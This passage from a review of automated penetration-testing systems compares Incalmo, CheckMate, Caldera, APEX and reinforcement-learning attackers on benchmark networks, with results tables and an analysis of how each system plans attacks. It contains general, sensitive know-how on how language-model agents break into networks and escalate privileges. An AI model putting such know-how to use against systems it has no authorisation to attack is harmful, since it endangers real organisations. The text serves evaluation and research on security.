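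The comparison also included Caldera, the only system without a language model. Caldera captured nothing in any of the ten networks, even though it came with more than 1,000 actions and a choice of planning strategies. There are good reasons not to read this as a bad result for symbolic planning.

The researchers ran Caldera with several strategies and reported only the most exhaustive one, because the others made no progress. That choice is generous to Caldera and hard to object to. However, the paper doesn't name the strategy or describe how far it got, so readers can't trace the result to a particular way of planning.

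A bigger problem is that a planner can use only the actions in its library. Caldera normally leaves out the break-in, but an attack on MHBench starts outside the network. Singer and colleagues don't report adding actions for the weaknesses in their networks. If the library had no action for breaking into the external web servers, no strategy could have succeeded. Caldera's tendency to attack its own starting machine fits this explanation, because it controlled no other machine. Bounty Hunter, the Caldera planner described earlier, succeeded elsewhere with custom actions and a prepared break-in.

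Incalmo's library, by contrast, contained exploits for the kinds of weakness that MHBench uses. Incalmo also borrowed Caldera's open-source components for controlling captured machines. The contrast between the two systems is therefore at least partly due to Incalmo's library fitting the test when Caldera's may not have.

### Forty networks, two systems

For the main comparison, Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo against only the strongest existing combination, ExpertPromptShell with Sonnet 4, using the same model for both. They did not test every system with every model because they estimated that this would cost up to $270,000 and take up to 937 days of running time. Each system had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each of the 40 networks.

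| Result over five trials | Incalmo | ExpertPromptShell |
|---|---|---|
| Captured at least one asset | 37 networks | 3 networks |
| Captured at least one asset in every trial | 28 networks | 0 networks |
| Captured at least half of the assets | 21 networks | 0 networks |
| Captured every asset | 9 networks | 0 networks |

ExpertPromptShell never captured more than 24% of a network's assets, and it did not capture more than Incalmo in any network. The difference is too large to be luck, and it doesn't depend on a lenient metric, because Incalmo leads by a wide margin on the strictest one.

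The 30 generated networks are the most important test because Incalmo's success on most of them shows that it can handle layouts nobody designed for it. Anthropic published a summary of an earlier version of the research, in which six models attacked the ten hand-designed networks, fully compromising five and partly compromising four. The summary acknowledges that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with those scenarios in mind, so the earlier results left open whether it would work on other networks.

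But the generated networks are new only in their layout, since their weaknesses all come from a fixed list of types that Incalmo's software covers. Singer and colleagues say that Incalmo can handle "unforeseen" networks as long as the vulnerabilities are known. More precisely, the vulnerabilities have to be in its library. Anthropic makes this point in its summary of the earlier version, saying that threatening real networks would require new tools.

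Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes, and no trial cost more than about $15 in model fees. These figures exclude the cost of the expert work of writing and maintaining the task software.

### What happens when parts are removed

Singer and colleagues then changed or removed parts of Incalmo to find out which of them mattered. They returned to the ten hand-designed networks for most of these tests and used three of them for the last:

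| Version of Incalmo | Models | Networks with at least one asset captured |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Ten, tested separately | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Without the five high-level tasks | The same ten | 0 of 10 with every model |
| Services hidden from the planning model | Several | 1 to 5 fewer than the complete version |
| Language models replace all the task software | Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |
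| A language model replaces one kind of task software | Sonnet 3.5 | Up to 3 of 3, depending on the task |

With Incalmo, all ten models, which ranged from GPT-4o mini and Haiku 3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4, captured at least one asset in most of the networks. The smaller models from each company captured at least one asset in nine networks and every asset in five, although these counts seem to pool their results, so any single model may have done less well. Larger models using ExpertPromptShell captured assets in only two networks. In the Equifax-inspired network, Sonnet 4 took one file using a shell, while Haiku 3.5, a much weaker model, took the data from all the databases using Incalmo. Singer and colleagues conclude that the level of abstraction at which a model plans matters more than its size.

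That conclusion fits these models and networks. Put another way, planning with five tasks isn't very hard. If GPT-4o mini can do it well enough to capture something, then the larger models failed with a shell mostly because of the work that Incalmo moved into software. Anthropic's later analysis of Sonnet 3.5 similarly inferred that the model could already reason strategically once something else handled the low-level actions. With only a shell, the model searched its own attacking machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and gave up before scanning the target network. With Incalmo, it took data from all 48 databases. That inference may give the model too much credit, because failing to look for the target is also a planning mistake, and one that is much harder to make when scanning is one of five choices on a menu.

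The most informative test removed the high-level tasks. The models could still query the database and the attack graph, and they had 19 predefined low-level actions, such as reading a file or running a particular exploit, which mirrored the library used to build the five tasks. The models didn't have to write exploits from scratch, yet they captured no assets in any of the 100 combinations of model and network. This suggests that working actions aren't enough, at least for models of this generation, which also needed someone to combine the actions into larger steps for them.

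This result is odd, however, because Sonnet 4 had captured data in two of the same networks with an ordinary shell, but captured none with 19 ready-made actions and a database. If the only difference were the level of planning, the ready-made actions should have helped. The most likely explanation is that being limited to a fixed set of actions was itself a handicap, since a model with a shell can improvise when no listed action fits. Singer and colleagues don't report how far these runs got or why they failed, so the experiment may exaggerate how much the high-level tasks contribute.

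Hiding the services from the planning model reduced performance less. One example is hard to interpret because it compares GPT-4o mini without the services, which succeeded in three networks, with the larger GPT-4o using them, which succeeded in eight. The range of one to five networks across models is better evidence that the services help. It probably understates their value, because the task software could still use them. For example, the lateral-movement program still queried the attack-graph service for paths. No version of Incalmo ran without any path search, so we don't know how much of its success depends on it.

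In the last test, the planning model still chose among the five tasks, but a language model with a shell carried them out. With Sonnet 3.5 in every role, the system captured nothing in the three networks. For some tasks, including lateral movement, the system could still succeed in all three networks when a language model replaced only that task's software. Singer and colleagues report that scanning, privilege escalation and exfiltration also showed promise, but they do not list finding information. Results with Sonnet 4 were similar.

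A language model can do each task fairly reliably and still fail at the whole attack, because the chance of failure grows with each task. Suppose a language model carries out any task correctly 70% of the time and the prewritten software never fails. An attack that needs each of the five tasks once would succeed 70% of the time if language models replaced the software for one task, but only $0.7^5$, or about 17%, of the time if they replaced it for all five. Real attacks repeat tasks many times, which makes the odds worse, although a planner can retry a failed task. Some of the failures may also be due to the limit of ten interactions per task that the researchers set for each language model to control costs.

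In this test, the planner had all five high-level tasks and the system still failed, which counts against a simple reading of the paper's main claim. These models needed to plan at a higher level in one experiment, but doing so was not enough in this one. It worked when reliable software carried out each task.

### How much of the result is about planning

The main comparison kept the model constant, which few comparisons in this field do, but changed nearly everything else. Incalmo has expert-built executors, while ExpertPromptShell relies on commands that the model writes. Incalmo also has a perceptor, which ExpertPromptShell lacks, and a path search that does some of the planning. The 37 successes against 3 therefore measure the combined effect of these changes, and are not evidence that a language model plans better or worse than a symbolic program.

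A direct test of the language model's contribution would replace only the model and keep Incalmo's tasks, database and network access. The replacement could be a classical planner, since the tasks already have fairly clear preconditions and effects. It could also be a fixed rule that applies every available task to every known machine. Such a rule would be wasteful and noisy, but MHBench doesn't penalise noise, and five tasks leave few choices. If the rule captured as much as Sonnet 4, the language model would be contributing very little. If it failed to make progress or ran out of time, that would be good evidence that the model's judgment matters. The paper contains neither test, and Caldera is a poor substitute because it used its own library.

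The experiments support, with some confidence, the narrower conclusion that models of 2024 and 2025 got much further when they could choose from a few reliable operations instead of having to write their own commands. Incalmo's developers wrote a small library of actions by hand, as the builders of classical planners do, but they didn't state the actions' preconditions formally and let a language model choose among them. This saves the developers from predicting every discovery, but it means that no program checks the plan for completeness.

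### What Incalmo missed

Without such a check, Incalmo left many assets behind. In 19 of the 40 networks, it captured fewer than half of the assets, even with all five trials pooled. In some runs the planner took one asset and stopped. It could have queried the attack-graph service for remaining paths, but in many trials it didn't. Singer and colleagues suspect that models' training data includes little about using attack graphs in large networks.

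The wording of the goal might also matter, though Singer and colleagues don't test different wordings. The paper's example instruction is to try to exfiltrate data from a network, and a model could reasonably consider that done after one file. Whatever the cause, a defender who reads the report of such a run would learn of one route and might assume it was the only one.

Wasted effort is another possible cause. In one trial, Haiku 3.5 had the software take over all 15 external web servers twice, which took 35 minutes. The database recorded what the model already controlled, but the model didn't have to check it. The run still succeeded. In a larger network, such a delay could make a run exceed the time limit, because the complete attack on the 48 databases took 54 of the 75 minutes available.

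The three networks in which Incalmo captured nothing each required one scan from outside, to find a vulnerable web server, and another from inside, to find a vulnerable database-management server that wasn't visible from outside. The planner didn't seem to account for the fact that a scan can give different results from different places, and neither the high-level tasks nor the services corrected for this. Better executors had removed many of the shell agents' errors, but most of the remaining failures were in planning.

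Singer and colleagues also didn't design Incalmo to account for detection or blocking, and MHBench has no defenders. Taking over 15 servers twice only slows the attack there, but in a monitored company network it would give defenders 30 chances to notice. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often Incalmo would succeed against an organisation that monitors its network.

### Tests by other groups

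Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested several agents, including Incalmo, on a university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. Incalmo, using GPT-5, stalled while surveying the network and reported no vulnerabilities. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, also using GPT-5, submitted seven vulnerabilities, four of them valid.

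Lin and colleagues blame the failure on Incalmo's "rigid task graph", but they give no further details, and the description doesn't quite match the published design, which lets the model order the tasks as it likes. The size of the network may also explain the failure, since it had about 160 times as many machines as the largest in MHBench. The assignment was different too. Participants had to find and report as many vulnerabilities as possible, whereas Incalmo's tasks are for reaching particular assets. Incalmo could also accept only a list of targets, while most other systems received full instructions. One failed run under these conditions isn't a fair measure of Incalmo, but it does show that success on 37 test networks doesn't automatically carry over to a live one, and that a fixed set of tasks can become a disadvantage when the job changes.

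Newer models have needed Incalmo less. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an Anthropic post reporting that Sonnet 4.5 could take all the simulated personal data from the Equifax-inspired network with only a shell and standard tools. It recognised the web server's weakness at once and wrote a working exploit from memory. In Anthropic's more detailed account, however, the model succeeded in only two of five trials, and the account of its attack lists "2+" database files. On five of the nine networks tested, it made no meaningful progress without Incalmo. Still, earlier models had done worse on the Equifax-inspired network. Sonnet 3.5 had failed to find the targets about a year earlier, and Sonnet 4 had taken only one file.

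In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran an agent built on a newer version of CAI against eight MHBench scenarios. Without Incalmo's tasks or services, it captured 67 of 164 flags (41%) and completed all the small and medium-sized scenarios. CAI with Sonnet 4 had captured nothing in Singer and colleagues' test. The improvement could come from the model, the newer software or both. The figures aren't directly comparable with Incalmo's, because the newer test used different scenarios and a 60-minute limit. Some of the researchers who ran it also develop CAI.

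When the same researchers used a smaller model of their own as the attacker, it captured no flags on MHBench, which is some evidence that the model mattered a great deal. With Incalmo, small models had done nearly as well as large ones. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' results suggest that without Incalmo, the difference between models is very large, and that the strongest models of 2026 can themselves do much of what Incalmo's developers had to write by hand. Nobody has published a test of Incalmo with one of those models on all 40 networks, which would show whether its tasks still help such a model or merely restrict it.

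## CheckMate: a classical planner directing a language model

Incalmo's language model chose from five tasks, with no formal statement of when each was possible. CheckMate, which Wang and colleagues introduced in December 2025, adds such a statement for every action so that a classical planner can check whether the action is possible. They reissued the paper as a technical report in March 2026 with the same experiments and results, so all known results on CheckMate's performance come from 2025 models.

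### The loop

CheckMate starts with whatever the tester already knows, which may be only the target's network address, and stores it as a set of facts. It then repeats these steps:

1. The planner checks whether any sequence of actions leads from the current facts to the goal. If one does, CheckMate carries it out.
2. If none does, the planner lists the actions whose preconditions hold.
3. A language model picks one of them.
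4. A language-model agent carries out the action, following a short prompt written for it in advance.
5. CheckMate adds the action's effects to its facts. If nobody could state the effects beforehand, a perceptor reads the output and writes them.

The loop stops when CheckMate reaches the goal or runs out of actions to try. If it runs out of actions, it reports that the target can't be solved.

In an example from the paper, the only action available at first is a scan of the target. The scan finds a web address, a remote-login service and signs of Confluence, a program for sharing documents. These findings make three more actions available: examining the web address, searching a collection of exploits for ones that affect the remote-login service, and doing the same for Confluence. In later rounds, CheckMate identifies two known vulnerabilities and finds a ready-made exploit for one of them,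 which gives it administrator rights.

Many of the actions come from public collections of exploits and vulnerability checks. Each of these actions has a fixed command structure with blanks for details such as the target's address or the name of an exploit. The planner fills in the blanks from its facts, so the language model has fewer chances to invent something.

In CheckMate's published pseudocode, the language model chooses the next action. This is a large part of planning, because many actions may be possible at once and only a few of them lead to progress. Wang and colleagues, however, describe the model as only interpreting output and carrying out simple tasks. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* similarly describes CheckMate as replacing the neural planner with a classical one.

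### Filling in effects afterwards

CheckMate relaxes classical planning's assumption of full knowledge by letting an action, such as a scan, have an undetermined effect that the perceptor fills in later. In the three-machine network described earlier, the person writing the model would no longer need to know that machine 2 stores a password. If a search of machine 2 found one, the perceptor would add it to the facts, and the login to machine 3 would become available.

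CheckMate's classical planner can't plan beyond an action whose effect is undetermined. It can't determine in advance that searching machine 2 might lead to machine 3, so the language model has to predict whether the search is worthwhile. Caldera's placeholders avoid this problem, at least in principle, because Miller and colleagues specify what kind of thing each action might discover. CheckMate's planner can find a complete plan only once all the remaining steps have known effects, which probably happens late in most attacks. Until then, it mainly filters out impossible actions.

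CheckMate also weakens the guarantee that every step's preconditions hold. It will offer the login only if its facts include a password, but a language model may have written that fact by mistake. The pseudocode adds facts but never removes them, so a false fact would remain for the rest of the run. So would a fact that stopped being true, such as control of a machine after the connection dropped. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* warns of a similar danger in systems that store their plans as graphs, where invented facts can corrupt later planning.

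The perceptor's mistakes also weaken completeness, the guarantee of finding any plan that exists. If the perceptor overlooks the password in a long output, the login never becomes available, and CheckMate may wrongly report that the target can't be solved. Letting a language model choose the actions weakens the guarantee less. CheckMate never removes facts, so a poor choice delays the useful actions but doesn't rule them out, unless the run hits a limit or the action crashes the real target.

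To reduce reading errors, Wang and colleagues use ordinary programs for output in a fixed format and a language model only for the rest. They don't report how often either makes mistakes, but a related experiment in *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (Varunsegar, 2026) gives a rough idea of the risk. Varunsegar used GPT-4.1, and GPT-4o for one batch, to translate sixteen documented attack techniques into 808 formal statements, and had to correct 11% of them. If the facts written during an attack had the same error rate, and the errors were independent, a chain that relied on five facts would have all five right only about 56% of the time. However, reading live output is a different task from translating documentation, and newer models may be better at both.

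Varunsegar also found an error in the first version of the formal model, which treated having administrator rights on a Windows machine as sufficient for using them over the network. In a test, the same command with the same credentials failed, then worked after a change to one Windows setting. Because the model used a single fact for both situations, a plan could pass every precondition check and still fail. CheckMate could make the same kind of mistake wherever one of its categories of facts, such as applications, web addresses, usernames or passwords, is too broad.

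### Results on 120 containers

Wang and colleagues ran CheckMate on the same 120 Vulhub containers as the existing systems and scored it on the same eleven milestones. In 88% of its attempts, CheckMate reached milestone 7, an interactive session with an ordinary user's rights. The table includes two further combinations that they tested to separate the effect of Claude Code's scaffold from that of its model:

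| System | With Sonnet 4.5 | With o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| CheckMate | 88% of attempts reached milestone 7 | No test |
| Claude Code | Strong results up to milestone 7 | Never reached milestone 3 |
| OpenInterpreter | Never reached milestone 3 | No test |
| PentestAgent | No test | No progress beyond milestone 4 |
| CAI | No test | Early milestones, behind PentestAgent |
| Codex | No test | Basic scanning only |
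| PentestGPT | No test | Sharp drop after milestone 1 |

Wang and colleagues don't name CheckMate's model in this test, but it was presumably Sonnet 4.5, since the setup was otherwise the same as Claude Code's. Gemini Code Assist, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, also got no further than basic scanning. Wang and colleagues list AutoPentester among the systems chosen for comparison, but it doesn't appear in their charts. They tested the original, hand-operated PentestGPT. The newer autonomous version that Lovelace et al. describe was documented in July 2026, too late for this comparison.

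According to the paper's summary, CheckMate improves on Claude Code's success rate by more than 20%, but it is unclear from the summary whether this means percent or percentage points. If the claim refers to milestone 7, Claude Code's rate was below about 73% if the figure means percent, or below 68% if it means percentage points. With 120 targets, either difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

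The researchers judged the milestones by hand, and the paper does not mention a second person grading them. This matters less for milestone 7 than for the early ones, because it is usually clear whether a system has opened a session, but deciding whether it has confirmed a weakness takes judgment.

The choice of targets is a bigger limitation. Most of the containers hold one vulnerable application, so the 88% mainly measures how often CheckMate can break into one machine through one publicly known vulnerability. Its actions come partly from public exploit collections, so it probably had a suitable exploit ready for many targets. Wang and colleagues don't report how many targets this applied to, or how CheckMate did on the others. The test also contains few long chains of dependent steps, where a classical planner should be most useful.

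PentestAgent's results are a reason for caution about any score from a single set of targets. Shen, Wang and colleagues introduced the system in *PentestAgent* (2024), and several of them later worked on CheckMate. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* reports that PentestAgent succeeded on 74.2% of its developers' own 67 targets but only 21% of a shared benchmark. Wang and colleagues report no results for CheckMate outside Vulhub.

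### Claude Code's scaffold and its model

Claude Code lost nearly all of its ability when the researchers replaced its model, and so did Sonnet 4.5 when they replaced its scaffold. The weaker combinations sometimes stopped to ask a person what to do. They also took pointless steps, such as creating local files before starting a scan. Wang and colleagues conclude that Claude Code's strength came from the combination of scaffold and model.

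The same test is also a reason to doubt the comparison with older systems. PentestGPT, PentestAgent and CAI all ran on o4-mini, which Wang and colleagues describe as the most powerful model each supported. Claude Code never confirmed an exploitable weakness with o4-mini, while PentestAgent, an older specialised system, did better with the same model. The older systems' poor results may therefore be due as much to their model as to how they plan.

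CheckMate has no such test. A run with o4-mini would show how much of the skill comes from the planner and the predefined actions. Incalmo let much weaker models do nearly as well as strong ones, and CheckMate might do the same. But CheckMate's language model also has to choose actions, run them and interpret much of the output, so a weak model could fail at any of these tasks.

The paper also doesn't name the agent that carries out CheckMate's actions. If it was Claude Code, the comparison between the two systems mostly measures the effect of adding the planner and the predefined actions. If it was another agent, the comparison also reflects that difference, which the test with OpenInterpreter suggests could matter a great deal.

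### Cost, time and consistency

Wang and colleagues compared the cost and speed of CheckMate and Claude Code on 20 selected tasks that both had solved, with both systems running the same model. CheckMate cost an average of $0.68 per task, 53% less than Claude Code, and took an average of 7.75 minutes, 54% less. These percentages imply that Claude Code averaged about $1.45 and 17 minutes per task. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower cost to symbolic planning, because Claude Code has to generate its plans and reasoning as text, and every token costs money.

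Including only tasks that both systems solved makes it easier to compare how directly they reached the goal, but it leaves out the time and money spent on failed runs. CheckMate continues until it has no actions left, so its failed runs could be long and expensive. The figures also exclude the work of writing the actions and their preconditions.

CheckMate was also more consistent than Claude Code. It succeeded in all three runs of every task in this comparison, while Claude Code did so on 75% of tasks. The comparison must have used a selection of tasks that CheckMate could solve, because 12% of its attempts on the full set fell short of milestone 7. CheckMate's cost and time also varied less between runs. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.13 for CheckMate and 0.45 for Claude Code on cost, and 0.09 and 0.33 on time.

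An attack on an old version of ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications, shows where Claude Code's extra effort went. CheckMate scanned the machine, confirmed the program's version and ran a matching exploit. Claude Code took 26 steps to CheckMate's three. Its first scans failed because they needed higher permissions, and it wrote its own scanning programs instead of requesting those permissions. It then switched repeatedly between attack methods before it got in.

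The step counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a single CheckMate action can include a full scan and several follow-up checks. Some of Claude Code's trouble also had little to do with planning. A predefined scan with the right permissions would have prevented the first detour, whether a planner or the language model had chosen that scan.

### Which part of CheckMate helps

Wang and colleagues tried two simpler ways to improve Claude Code. In one, it could look up descriptions of more than 14,000 exploits and security checks. In the other, it kept a structured plan in a file, updated the file after every command and used it to choose the next step. They ran both versions, plain Claude Code and CheckMate three times on each of 20 tasks. The brackets give the range for the middle half of the results:

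| System | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $1.43 (1.02–1.88) | 12.7 minutes (10.5–19.3) |
| Claude Code with a structured plan | $1.11 (0.53–1.39) | 10.6 minutes (7.4–17.2) |
| Claude Code with lookup | $0.86 (0.63–1.19) | 11.8 minutes (7.7–15.1) |
| CheckMate | $0.56 (0.48–0.79) | 6.9 minutes (5.6–8.6) |

Lookup reduced the median cost by 40% but the time by 7%. The structured plan reduced cost by 22% and time by 17%, and CheckMate reduced cost by 61% and time by 46%. Better knowledge of tools may therefore account for much of CheckMate's cost saving, but it explains little of the time saving.

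The rest of the saving may not come from classical planning. With lookup, Claude Code still had to write its own commands from the descriptions it found, whereas CheckMate's actions supply most of the command. No version combined lookup with the structured plan, and none gave a language model CheckMate's full set of actions without the planner. All four systems got in at least once, so the test can't show why CheckMate succeeded more often than Claude Code on the full 120 containers.

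The missing version would be especially interesting because Incalmo's models captured nothing when they had only ready-made low-level actions, while CheckMate usually succeeded with actions that are also fairly low-level. The difference might come from CheckMate's planner, which hides actions that can't work yet. It could also come from CheckMate's newer model and much simpler targets.

### Whether a classical planner could do this alone

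Wang and colleagues did not compare CheckMate with any purely symbolic system. They left out ChainReactor because it deals only with privilege escalation, which is reasonable for a test that is mostly about breaking in. They also excluded older automated systems, saying these lack reproducible implementations and can't run by themselves. That claim is too broad, since Caldera has a reproducible implementation and can run by itself, although it would have needed new actions for the break-in to make the test fair. Aurora, an earlier system by Wang and colleagues, would have needed a description of each target beforehand.

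*Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes APEX, a more recent system that gives symbolic search that kind of information. APEX starts with a low-privileged account on a Unix machine and runs scripts that collect facts about the machine's files, users, scheduled tasks and software without changing anything. As in CheckMate, a planner then lists the available actions, drawing on a library of 19 and covering one phase of the attack at a time. But APEX chooses among them by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and concentrates on the most successful branches. It uses a language model only to turn the finished attack chains into reports for analysts. On 291 live cloud machines, APEX found nine previously unreported attack chains.

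APEX can simulate an action before taking it because it has already collected the relevant facts, whereas CheckMate can't simulate a scan whose results it doesn't know. A language model's judgement is therefore probably most useful while the attacker is still discovering the target, and less necessary once most of the facts are known. Ying and colleagues study only attackers who already have access to the machine, so their results don't show whether a planner could manage the break-in that makes up most of the Vulhub test.

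Wang and colleagues' experiments don't measure how much the language model's choices contribute to CheckMate's performance. The simplest test would be to pick the next action at random from the planner's list and keep everything else the same. Since poor choices mostly cause delay, this version might eventually break into many of the same containers, and the extra time it needed would show how much the model's choices contribute.

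## Learned planners and networks with active defenders

CheckMate's language model chooses actions using knowledge it gained from text. A reinforcement learning program instead attacks simulated networks many thousands of times and learns which actions tend to work in each situation. Some of the simulators also include defenders, which MHBench and the Vulhub tests lack.

### How a simulator trains an attack policy

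Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, trained attackers in a simulator called StochNASim. The *state* describes every machine in the network, including its software and how much control the attacker has over it. The *actions* are scans, exploits and privilege escalations, each aimed at one machine. As in the POMDPs described earlier, each action earns a *reward* and a *policy* determines which action to take. Here the policy is written $\pi(a|s)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return of one attack is

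$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In StochNASim, an agent loses 1 point for a scan and 3 for an exploit or privilege escalation, and earns 100 for full control of one of the two sensitive machines. Suppose it scans a sensitive machine's services, exploits one of them, scans the machine's running processes and then gains full control. The rewards are −1, −3, −1 and 97, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the return is about 89. The first three steps lose points, so the agent has to learn during training that they make the fourth possible. Simon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than expected, and limits how far each update can change the policy.

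The simulator enforces preconditions. For example, privilege escalation fails unless the attacker already has ordinary access to the machine. A classical planner's action library contains these rules, but this agent has to infer them from failed actions.

The agent also sees only the result of its latest action, so it needs memory. Simon and colleagues compared plain PPO with four versions that had access to earlier observations. The most successful version added a running record of everything the agent had discovered. It finished learning after about 1 million steps, compared with 2 million for a version with a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) and 4 million for the others. PentestGPT v2 similarly benefited from a separate memory. A simple record works well in StochNASim partly because nothing there reverses the attacker's progress. If a defender restored a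 captured machine, the record would no longer be accurate.

Training in a simulator is fast because the simulator leaves out most of the technical work. In StochNASim, for example, an exploit is an action with a 90% chance of success against a matching machine. *NASimJax* (2026) introduces a faster simulator of the same kind and describes it as suitable for studying how attackers find routes through a network, but not for studying active defenders or the details of exploits.

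### Why a policy can fail on a new network

A policy can do well in training by memorising the network. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied this by training attackers on five versions of a simulated company network and testing them on a sixth. All six had the same layout, software and goal, and differed only in the machines' network addresses. Attackers that relied on specific addresses, instead of looking for the machine that held the data, did well on the familiar versions and much worse on the new one.

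Describing machines by their properties, such as which services they ran, made the learned behaviour transfer substantially better. Letting an attacker retrain briefly on the new network recovered part of the lost performance. Language-model agents had the highest success rate on the sixth version, although they sometimes got stuck repeating invalid actions.

New addresses are about the mildest change a network can undergo, so failing this test suggests a policy would also struggle with larger changes. Simon and colleagues tried to prevent memorisation by generating a new network of five to eight machines for every simulated attack. Memorising specific addresses doesn't help the policy in this setup, but all the networks come from one generator with two operating systems and two services, so a policy that does well on them could still fail on a real company network.

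### Learned and language-model attackers compared

*No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct comparison of the two approaches. Its attackers shared a structure in which a planner set a broad goal for one part of the network and an executor chose an action at every step. The planner and executor were both PPO policies in half of the attackers and both language models with no extra training in the other half.

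Of the three learned attackers, one made a new plan every ten steps, one did so earlier if the defender acted, and one made a new plan whenever a trained component triggered one. The language models were a larger version of gpt-oss for planning, a smaller version for execution, and two small security models, Foundation-Sec and DeepHat.

The researchers tested all six attackers in three settings. CAGE-4 is a company network in the simulator CybORG, and its defender was the strongest published for that scenario. The other two settings were networks of 100 and 1,010 machines in a simulator called Cyberwheel, each with its own trained defender. This gave 18 configurations with 200 simulated attacks each. An attack succeeded if it disrupted at least one machine. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of attacks that gained full control of a machine, and the second is the percentage that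 succeeded:

| Attacker | CAGE-4 | Cyberwheel, 100 machines | Cyberwheel, 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, new plan every ten steps | 76.5 / 68.5 | 89.0 / 81.0 | 3.5 / 0 |
| Learned, new plan after defender events | 81.0 / 72.0 | 65.5 / 62.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Learned, trained timing | 81.5 / 78.5 | 60.0 / 51.0 | 0 / 0 |
| gpt-oss | 100 / 2.0 | 55.0 / 33.5 | 44.5 / 19.5 |
| Foundation-Sec | 96.0 / 18.0 | 85.0 / 50.5 | 91.0 / 55.0 |
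| DeepHat | 20.0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The best learned attacker won in CAGE-4 and on the smaller Cyberwheel network, but every learned attacker failed on the larger one. Differences as large as 78.5% against 18.0% can't be due to chance. The ranking of the three learned attackers is less certain, because each was a separately trained policy and results can vary between training runs.

All 18 configurations compromised at least one machine in every attack, so the differences arose later. On the 1,010-machine network, the learned attackers found an average of 21 to 50 machines per attack and took over their entry machine, but almost never gained full control of it. Full control was possible, since Foundation-Sec gained it in 91% of attacks. In CAGE-4, the language models stalled one stage later. gpt-oss gained full control of a machine in every attack but disrupted one in only 2%. DeepHat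 compromised the most machines there, 7.81 per attack, but rarely gained full control of any.

*No One Architecture Fits All* recommends learned policies where rewards are frequent, and language models where the network is large and success depends on prior knowledge. The reward functions it describes don't fit this advice. In CAGE-4, the learned attackers earned nothing until they disrupted a machine or made legitimate users' requests fail. In Cyberwheel, they earned points at every stage, including 20 for privilege escalation, but still failed on the larger network. They may have failed because each discovery also earned points, which could have made exploring a large network more attractive than escalating privileges. The researchers didn't systematically test other rewards, so the cause remains unclear.

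The CAGE-4 result also provides little evidence about planning. When the researchers scrambled the learned planner's goals, the executor took exactly the same number of each type of action. The planner had no effect, so the learned attackers' lead in CAGE-4 came entirely from their executors. The researchers report this test only for CAGE-4.

The learned attackers had trained in the same simulator, while the language models had not. All three language-model attackers also used open models far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Because of these differences, the results are a poor guide to what a leading language model would achieve, but they are still good evidence that a ranking from one network may not hold on another.

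### A language model guiding a learned controller

Some of the same researchers had combined the two approaches in May. Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration*, used a language model to set an objective every 20 steps, or sooner after a failed action. A PPO controller then chose one of ten types of action at every step. The test was again CAGE-4 with the same defender, but an attack succeeded if it compromised at least one machine beyond the starting foothold:

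| Attacker | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B with learned controller | 100% |
| The same, with written reflections between attacks | 99.5% |
| Foundation-Sec with learned controller | 94% |
| The same, with written reflections between attacks | 91% |
| Best language model alone (QwQ-32B) | 30% |
| Foundation-Sec alone | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B alone | 1% |
| Learned controller alone | 0% |

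Eight of the 14 language models tested alone never succeeded. Foundation-Sec succeeded in only 13 of its 200 attacks, despite attempting 21,746 exploits and other attack actions. A much smaller model with a trained controller succeeded every time, so the controller made up for most of what the language models lacked.

The study concludes that neither approach is sufficient alone, but the learning-only result supports this only weakly. The controller had settled into repeating one discovery action, and Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the reward for the combined system and did not adjust it for learning alone. Five months later, their fully learned attacker, trained with a different reward, disrupted machines in 78.5% of CAGE-4 attacks. Disruption is a stricter test than compromise, so the earlier 0% reflects how the researchers trained the controller rather than a limit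 of reinforcement learning.

Unlike the learning-only controller, the combined system could also earn 1 point for following the language model's plan, compared with 0.2 for discovering a machine and 0.5 for scanning one. The language model may therefore have helped mainly during training, by steering the controller towards useful actions. Scrambling its plans after training, as the researchers later did with the learned planner, would show whether the controller still needed them. The May study doesn't report such a test.

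### Prerequisite masks

The controller in the May study also followed a rule that it didn't have to learn. Before each choice, the software removed every action that had no valid target in the current state. Such a filter is called a prerequisite mask. If $z_a$ is the policy's score for action $a$, and $m_a$ is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one, the standard way to apply a mask is

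$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{m_a e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m_b e^{z_b}}$$

A forbidden action then has a probability of exactly zero, however high its score. For example, if the attacker has no access to any machine, privilege escalation has no valid target, so the controller can't choose it.

The mask acts as an ordering constraint, making it impossible to take a step before the one it must follow. In CAGE-4, each stage of an attack must follow the previous stage on the same machine, and the shortest route from discovery to disruption takes ten steps. Without a mask, a controller would spend much of its training attempting steps too early. Shaikh and colleagues also used a softer constraint, with penalties of 0.05 to 0.1 points that discourage out-of-order actions but don't prevent them, such as trying to disrupt a machine before gaining full control of it.

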